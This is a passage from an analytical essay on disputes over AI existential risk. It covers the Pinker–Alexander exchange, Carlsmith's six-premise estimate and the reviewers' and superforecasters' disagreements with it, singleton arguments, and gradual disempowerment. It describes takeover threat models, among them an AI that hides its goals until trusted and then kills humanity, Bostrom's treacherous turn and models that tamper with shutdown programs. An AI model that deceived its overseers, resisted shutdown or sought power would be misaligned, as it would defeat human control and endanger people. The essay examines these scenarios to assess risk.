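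The distinction is sound, but Pinker hasn't always kept to it. Saying that a theory projects an alpha-male psychology is a claim about the people who hold it. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces a comment in which he wrote that people worried about AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The habit he meant was building long chains of abstract reasoning on dubious assumptions. That criticism is fair if he can identify the dubious assumptions, but the remark about membership adds nothing to it. Alexander's complaint is also partly about what other people wrote and Pinker passed on, so Pinker could have spread insults about the group even if he never insulted Alexander.

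Alexander (2026) replied on October 6 in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth and said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was "dishonorable". He promised to answer Pinker's arguments first and impugn his honour afterwards.

The first argument was about intelligence, and Alexander quoted Pinker's view that people concerned about AI risk treat it as a single quantity that can grow without limit, when any real system is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn about the world through observation and experiment. Alexander answered that he needs to claim only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He added that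 the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, and that psychologists have found a similar general factor in rats and primates.

He also reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 Gary Marcus had observed that early models couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would manage it and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Alexander called him stubborn, which is a remark about his character, but the failed predictions do justify giving less weight to Pinker's expectations about AI's abilities. They give much less reason to doubt what he says about motives, because even a machine that was better than people at everything would have to want something, or act as if it did, before it resisted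 anyone.

On November 23, Pinker (2026) replied at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the grimmer ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In that ending, a superintelligent AI waits until people think they have solved alignment, gives them cures and prosperity, and then kills them with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at one in five to one in three, and that 2027, which the authors considered the most likely year when they published, was about six weeks away.

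The passage is a poor example of projected machismo, however. The AI in it covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and kills the remaining humans because it finds them "too much of an impediment". It does not want to humiliate or rule anyone. A reader can doubt nearly every step of the story, including whether a trained system would have such a goal and whether it could carry out the plan, but these are doubts about AI rather than about the writers' psychology.

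Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, complains that the public "sees a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what they are arguing about. A bet would be better than a debate or a duel, and Pinker wrote in his first letter that he shares Alexander's appreciation of bets, as long as they are about verifiable predictions. The two men could bet on whether next year's models will still tamper with a shutdown program after being clearly told not to, and neither man's fear or calm would affect who won.

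## Takeover and the single dominant power: where judgement enters

A bet on shutdown tests would settle only part of the dispute between Pinker and Alexander. To take over, an AI that resists shutdown would still have to escape its makers' control, gain far more power and keep that power while people tried to stop it. Nobody can test those steps yet, so researchers have to estimate how likely they are, and their dispositions can affect the answer more.

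### Six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put a number on every step of the argument for takeover. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report while working at Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand how power would help them. He argued that by 2070:

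1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity (40%).
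6. That will be an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in the value of humanity's future (95%).

Each percentage assumes that the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith could multiply them, and he got about 5%. The argument also depends on instrumental convergence, but Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough form of it.

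Two readers could both accept the structure of Carlsmith's argument, yet one might raise five of his probabilities by 10 to 30 percentage points while the other lowers them by the same amounts.

| Premise | Relaxed reader | Carlsmith | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems possible | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 10% | 40% | 70% |
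| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 0.2% | 5% | 27% |

The worried reader ends up with a risk five times Carlsmith's, and the relaxed reader with about a thirtieth of it. Checking the premises one at a time might not reveal any bias, because 40% and 70% are both ordinary guesses about a question nobody can test. A tendency toward high or low numbers is visible only when all of them are compared, and even then it could come from the evidence. For example, a reader who has good reason to think governments react slowly to new dangers should raise several of the numbers at once.

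Carlsmith acknowledged that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also wrote that the friends and colleagues he talked to most about AI risk were "heavily selected" for being concerned about it, and that he expected this to distort his thinking in ways he couldn't fully correct. The forecaster Nuño Sempere similarly wrote in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* (2023) that the social pressure in his own circle made him uneasy.

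### Twelve reviewers and a panel of forecasters

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report, and Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews. The reviewers' estimates of the overall risk ran from Thorstad's 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77% from Nate Soares. Half of them put it at 2% or less. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares praised the report as clear and well reasoned but called its 5% estimate "much too low".

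Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters estimate the same premises. They first worked alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, and gave their final answers in May 2023. The table compares their medians with the range among ten of the reviewers. It leaves out Soares, who merged several premises, and an anonymous computer scientist who may have misread one.

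| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems possible | 65% | 10% to 90% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% to 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |

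If a general tendency to worry explained the reviewers' answers, each reviewer's estimates should be consistently higher or consistently lower than Carlsmith's. Four of the ten fit this pattern. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, was above Carlsmith on every premise and reached a final estimate of 65%. The forecaster Eli Lifland was never below Carlsmith and reached 30%. Leopold Aschenbrenner and the researcher Ben Garfinkel were never above him and reached 0.5% and 0.4%, respectively.

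The other six were more worried than Carlsmith about some steps and less worried about others. The philosopher David Wallace gave only a 10% chance that such systems would be possible by 2070, but a 95% chance that they would do enormous damage if people built them without solving the safety problem. An anonymous software engineer gave 90% for the systems and 10% for the damage. Both put the overall risk at 2%, so they would have given the same answer to a survey question about P(doom) alone.

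Thorstad's tiny estimate also comes from particular judgements rather than from a general calm about AI risk. He thought the systems were more likely to be possible than Carlsmith did, but he gave only 0.1% to the premise that safe versions would be much harder to build and 0.5% to disempowerment. If he had accepted Carlsmith's 40% for both, his total would have been about 0.7%.

The superforecasters show the same mixture. Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that they put the overall risk at 1%, a fifth of his own estimate. Yet they were more confident than he was that people will be able to build powerful AI, will want to, and will find it hard to make safe. Multiplying these three premises gives 42% with their medians and 21% with his numbers. But if all three hold, his numbers imply a 25% chance of existential catastrophe,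 while theirs imply 0.5%.

Most of that gap is about whether people would notice and correct the failures. Carlsmith gives reasons on both sides. Early accidents could lead to recalls, laws and international agreements, and humanity has sometimes held back from a technology it could have used, as with human cloning, or nuclear power after several accidents. But if AI improves very quickly, people will have little time to learn from each failure. Careful companies may also lose business to careless ones, and an AI that plans far ahead may attempt something like Bostrom's treacherous turn.

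The superforecasters and Carlsmith could agree on this whole list and still give very different estimates. Carlsmith thinks much of the disagreement is about how much weight each consideration deserves, which is harder to argue about than whether it counts at all. A person's worldview can easily affect those weights. Someone who expects institutions to cope will give more weight to the recalls and treaties, while someone who has spent years studying how institutions fail will give more to the race between companies.

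Unlike the others, the last premise is largely a matter of ethics. Aschenbrenner gave it 50%, partly because he thought the values of AI systems that escaped control might be only slightly off, or even better than ours. Carlsmith said he was less inclined to defer to the superforecasters on this premise, since skill at forecasting doesn't make anyone an authority on what a good future is. Carlsmith did lower his confidence somewhat in response to their other answers, which were lower than his, because he would have counted higher ones as support.

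### Does the format push the number down?

The superforecasters estimated the overall risk at 1%, but their median probabilities multiply to only 0.2%. Kokotajlo estimated it at 65%, but his six probabilities multiply to 44%. Part of the superforecasters' gap may arise because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the individual forecasters' products. But some researchers think that multiplying probabilities in this way itself produces answers that are too low.

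Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his account of it. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each and arrived at 2%. Yudkowsky thinks people who do this tend not to fully imagine how different the world would look if the earlier stages had already happened, and tend to forget that an event can come about by other routes. They also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely. Someone who never goes above 90% can't give more than about 53% to a claim with six premises, or about 28% to one with twelve, however strong the evidence. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

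His other example was jefftk's own estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Jefftk answered that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and had wanted the result to be high. He also pointed out that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each step, and that this works much better than guessing the total. He wrote that someone would have to collect many more than two examples to tell whether the method usually helps or hurts.

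The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* applies the same criticism in the other direction, to arguments that list many ways for something to happen. If a concerned researcher names ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 65%. People who find 10% reasonable for each route may not notice that they have slightly overestimated all ten.

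Carlsmith tried to check for this by rewriting the argument with three premises instead of six, and by rewriting it in terms of things going well instead of badly. He got about 5% each time, but conceded that this was weak reassurance because he already had his original numbers in mind. He also noted that his 5% was a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. He still defended breaking the claim up, in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, because someone making a single overall guess can overlook how many things have to go wrong.

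Sempere drew the fairest conclusion. When a breakdown gives a lower number than a direct guess, the breakdown may be biased, or it may correctly show that the event requires many separate things. He suggested giving some weight to each possibility, and leaned towards the second for an AI catastrophe. A researcher can therefore influence the answer before estimating anything, by choosing whether to list the steps a disaster requires or the different ways it could happen.

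### How afraid do you expect to be?

In May 2022, a year after finishing the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. He later explained that he had thought about what 5% implied. If there was a 65% chance that the systems would be possible, the risk once they were possible would be about 8%. He tried to imagine facing machines that surpassed humans at science, strategy and persuasion, and expected to be "more than 8% scared".

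Carlsmith revised his probability because of a feeling he expected to have, in order to make his present and future beliefs consistent. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model will be frighteningly capable. If it is, they expect to put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Their estimate today should then be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). If they say 10% because the model still seems distant and abstract, they are ignoring something they already expect to learn.

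But the calculation is only as reliable as the future reaction. As Carlsmith acknowledges, a man with a fear of flying knows that he will think a crash is likely once he is on the plane, and he shouldn't adopt that opinion on the ground. Carlsmith decided to trust his future self, who will have seen more of what AI can do. A sceptic could reply that his future self will also have spent more years among friends selected for their concern about AI risk.

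Growing more worried can be reasonable. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If you then pass the spot where a "no waterfall" sign would have stood and see none, the risk rises to 10%, although you still expect to survive. A sceptic who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably harmless could become more worried in the same way as it approaches. But this reasoning justifies only a limited rise. If you jumped from 8% to 50% on seeing no sign, either you had learned something else or your first estimate was wrong.

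Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he put the chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future in double digits. Commenters asked why he would accept Anthropic shares, and he agreed that they could bias him. An Anthropic employee replied that, in their own case, colleagues and status were a much stronger influence than shares. If colleagues and status also influence Carlsmith, a later change in his estimate would be hard to attribute to either his new colleagues or his finances, because the move changed both.

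### Why expect a single power?

Carlsmith's argument is about the total power that many AI systems gain, so it doesn't require one AI or one company to dominate the world. Bostrom's claim about a singleton, or single dominant power, is an additional one, and he gave two main reasons for it.

The first is that a leading project could get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the usual gap between competitors with the time AI might need to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and in other technological races the gap was often shorter. If the transition took decades, many projects would go through it together, but if it took days, the leader would probably finish before anyone else began.

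Rapid self-improvement could make the transition so short. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Suppose one company is six months ahead of another. If AI systems double in ability every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If they double every month, the same lead makes the leader's systems 64 times as capable.

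Bostrom's other reason is that a single power could be very stable, because advanced surveillance and weapons could let it detect rivals early and stop them. He considered the objection that the United States did not use its monopoly on atomic weapons after 1945 to take over the world. He thought an AI might be less restrained, because it wouldn't answer to voters, rely on officials who might refuse orders, or be as averse to risk.

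Judgement enters mainly in estimating how fast AI would improve. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this at length in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected a local take-off, in which one AI project improves itself so fast that the rest of the world can't follow. He noted that in human evolution, fairly small changes to a brain built much like a chimpanzee's led to cities and spacecraft. He argued that a few insights into how minds work might have an equally large effect on an AI.

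Hanson also thought that change could be extremely fast. He estimated that the world economy had doubled roughly every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry, and that machine intelligence might shorten the doubling time to between a week and a month. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together. He thought innovation consists mostly of many small improvements that firms buy, sell and copy, so no single team could do without the improvements made by others.

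Yudkowsky and Hanson therefore disagreed less about speed than about whether progress would be concentrated in one place. Each generalized from history, Yudkowsky from the evolution of the brain and Hanson from the growth of economies. Either comparison could be right, and neither man's choice proves that his background misled him.

### Cultural explanations

Critics have suggested several cultural sources for the expectation of a singleton. One is the technology business, where a single firm often captures most of a market, as Google did in search. This resembles Chiang's suggestion that people in Silicon Valley fear an AI that behaves like their own companies. There is also a direct connection through the investor Peter Thiel, an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute who later published a book in praise of monopolies. But Yudkowsky was writing about a sudden take-off before Thiel gave him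 money, and Good described the intelligence explosion decades before Google existed.

Religion is another suggested source. Robert Geraci argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books about robotics and AI repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. They describe a flawed present, a sudden break coming soon, and a perfect new world where people have new bodies. Geraci compared the texts in detail, so his evidence is stronger than a loose resemblance. However, his main examples were Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to people living on as software, so his account fits the hope that AI will save us better than the fear that a single AI will rule us.

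Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* finds that fears of technology destroying civilization are much more recent than religious fears of apocalypse. They had little popular following before the First World War. After it, people feared bombers and poison gas, and later nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution and global warming. The article concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". It adds that such fears regularly lead to calls for a world authority. In 1932 Clement Attlee, a future British prime minister, wanted international control of civil aviation because he thought air warfare would otherwise wipe out civilization.

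This record is a reason to be wary of the next prediction, but a weaker one than it seems. If a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it. Some disasters also didn't happen because people acted on the warnings. Palladium itself mentions that wealthy countries made factories clean up their waste in the 1970s and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The article also accepts that readers should judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

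Attlee's example is also relevant to the suggestion that people expect a singleton because they like central control. He wanted international control because he feared bombing, so his fear came before his taste for authority. Among AE Studio's alignment researchers, scores for valuing liberty were spread around the middle, which does not suggest that they share a liking for central power. Bostrom did think a singleton could be good, but he could have reached that view after concluding that one was likely.

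Similar explanations could apply to people who reject the singleton. Economists spend their careers studying markets, where competitors copy good ideas and large leads tend to shrink, and Hanson could have carried this expectation over to AI. Carlsmith mentions that academic economists generally don't expect AI to cause explosive growth, which suggests that the profession has a common outlook. But Hanson expected far more explosive growth than most of his colleagues did, and he had worked as an AI researcher for years before he became an economist. Economists also study monopolies, and LeCun, who isn't an economist, makes the same argument as Hanson. Koçak and colleagues recorded his view that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He spent years at Meta, which gave many of its models away, so self-interest or professional loyalty could explain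 his view as easily as training in economics explains Hanson's.

So far the evidence for all these explanations is mostly resemblance, with a few personal connections. Nobody seems to have asked AI researchers whether they expect a singleton and compared the answers with their training, religion or politics. A survey could also include questions about whether one firm will dominate cloud computing, or whether one country will become the dominant military power. People who expect a single winner in these areas as well as in AI are probably following a general habit of thought, while those who expect one only in AI are more likely to have reasons specific to AI, such as self-improvement.

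### The race in late 2026

In late 2026 no company had a decisive lead. On October 28, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index run by Artificial Analysis, a testing company. Three weeks later, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) ranked Google's newest model third, behind one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The best models that anyone can download come from Chinese companies and are some months behind.

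These facts fit Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's. Progress has needed enormous amounts of computing power, and several companies have kept pace with each other by using similar methods. The rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and the leading companies have stronger ones they haven't released. But their rivals have matched each new release so quickly that a large hidden lead seems unlikely.

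A lead of a few months could still become decisive if AI began to improve itself much faster. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration*, reported that its agents completed about 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. However, these are short tasks chosen by humans, and inventing new methods seems harder. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, had two models try to match a recent training method that humans had developed and the models hadn't seen. The better model achieved 15% of the method's gain.

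Someone who expects a singleton can respond to close competition today by saying that the decisive moment hasn't come yet. That is consistent with Bostrom's argument, but it means such competition would never count against their view. To make the view testable, they could say in advance how large a lead they expect once AI does most AI research. Someone who agrees with Hanson could likewise say how large a lead would change their mind.

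### Losing control without a singleton

Some concerned researchers have developed threat models in which no one becomes dominant. The most influential is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. The paper starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI takes over more and more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people.

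Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence through a series of steps that each seemed sensible, without any AI plotting against them. A firm that keeps human managers may lose to one that replaces them with AI, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies may pay less attention to voters, as some oil-rich states do now. These effects could reinforce each other, because companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to change the laws that protect workers.

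This argument doesn't depend on several of the premises that sceptics attack, including a sudden take-off and an AI that hides its intentions. But it does assume, among other things, that voters won't use their remaining power in time. A sceptic can reply that people have kept control of other systems that once seemed likely to escape them, and that power held by owners of capital is still held by people.

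The growing interest in such models could mean that concerned researchers responded to evidence, looking for dangers that didn't depend on a singleton after competition between companies made one look less likely. It could also mean that they were attached to the conclusion and found a new argument when the old one weakened, as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict. Carlsmith's report cites several writers who thought the case for AI risk had "shifted" or "drifted" over time. He saw some of this himself but thought the core of the case had stayed the same, and he had never considered a concentrated take-off essential to it.

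We can't tell from a single P(doom) which explanation is right. Suppose a researcher put the risk at 20%, half of it from a singleton. If she now thinks a singleton is half as likely, her estimate should fall to 15%, unless she has added 5 points for another danger. If she still says 20%, she may have learned about gradual disempowerment and weighed it carefully, or she may have raised her estimate of other dangers just to keep the same total. Separate estimates for each threat model, recorded before and after she changed her mind, would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

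The same applies to a sceptic who used to put the risk at 0.1% because he thought advanced AI was a century away. If he now expects it within twenty years but still says 0.1% because he trusts people to correct its failures, he should be able to show that he trusted them just as much before he changed his forecast.
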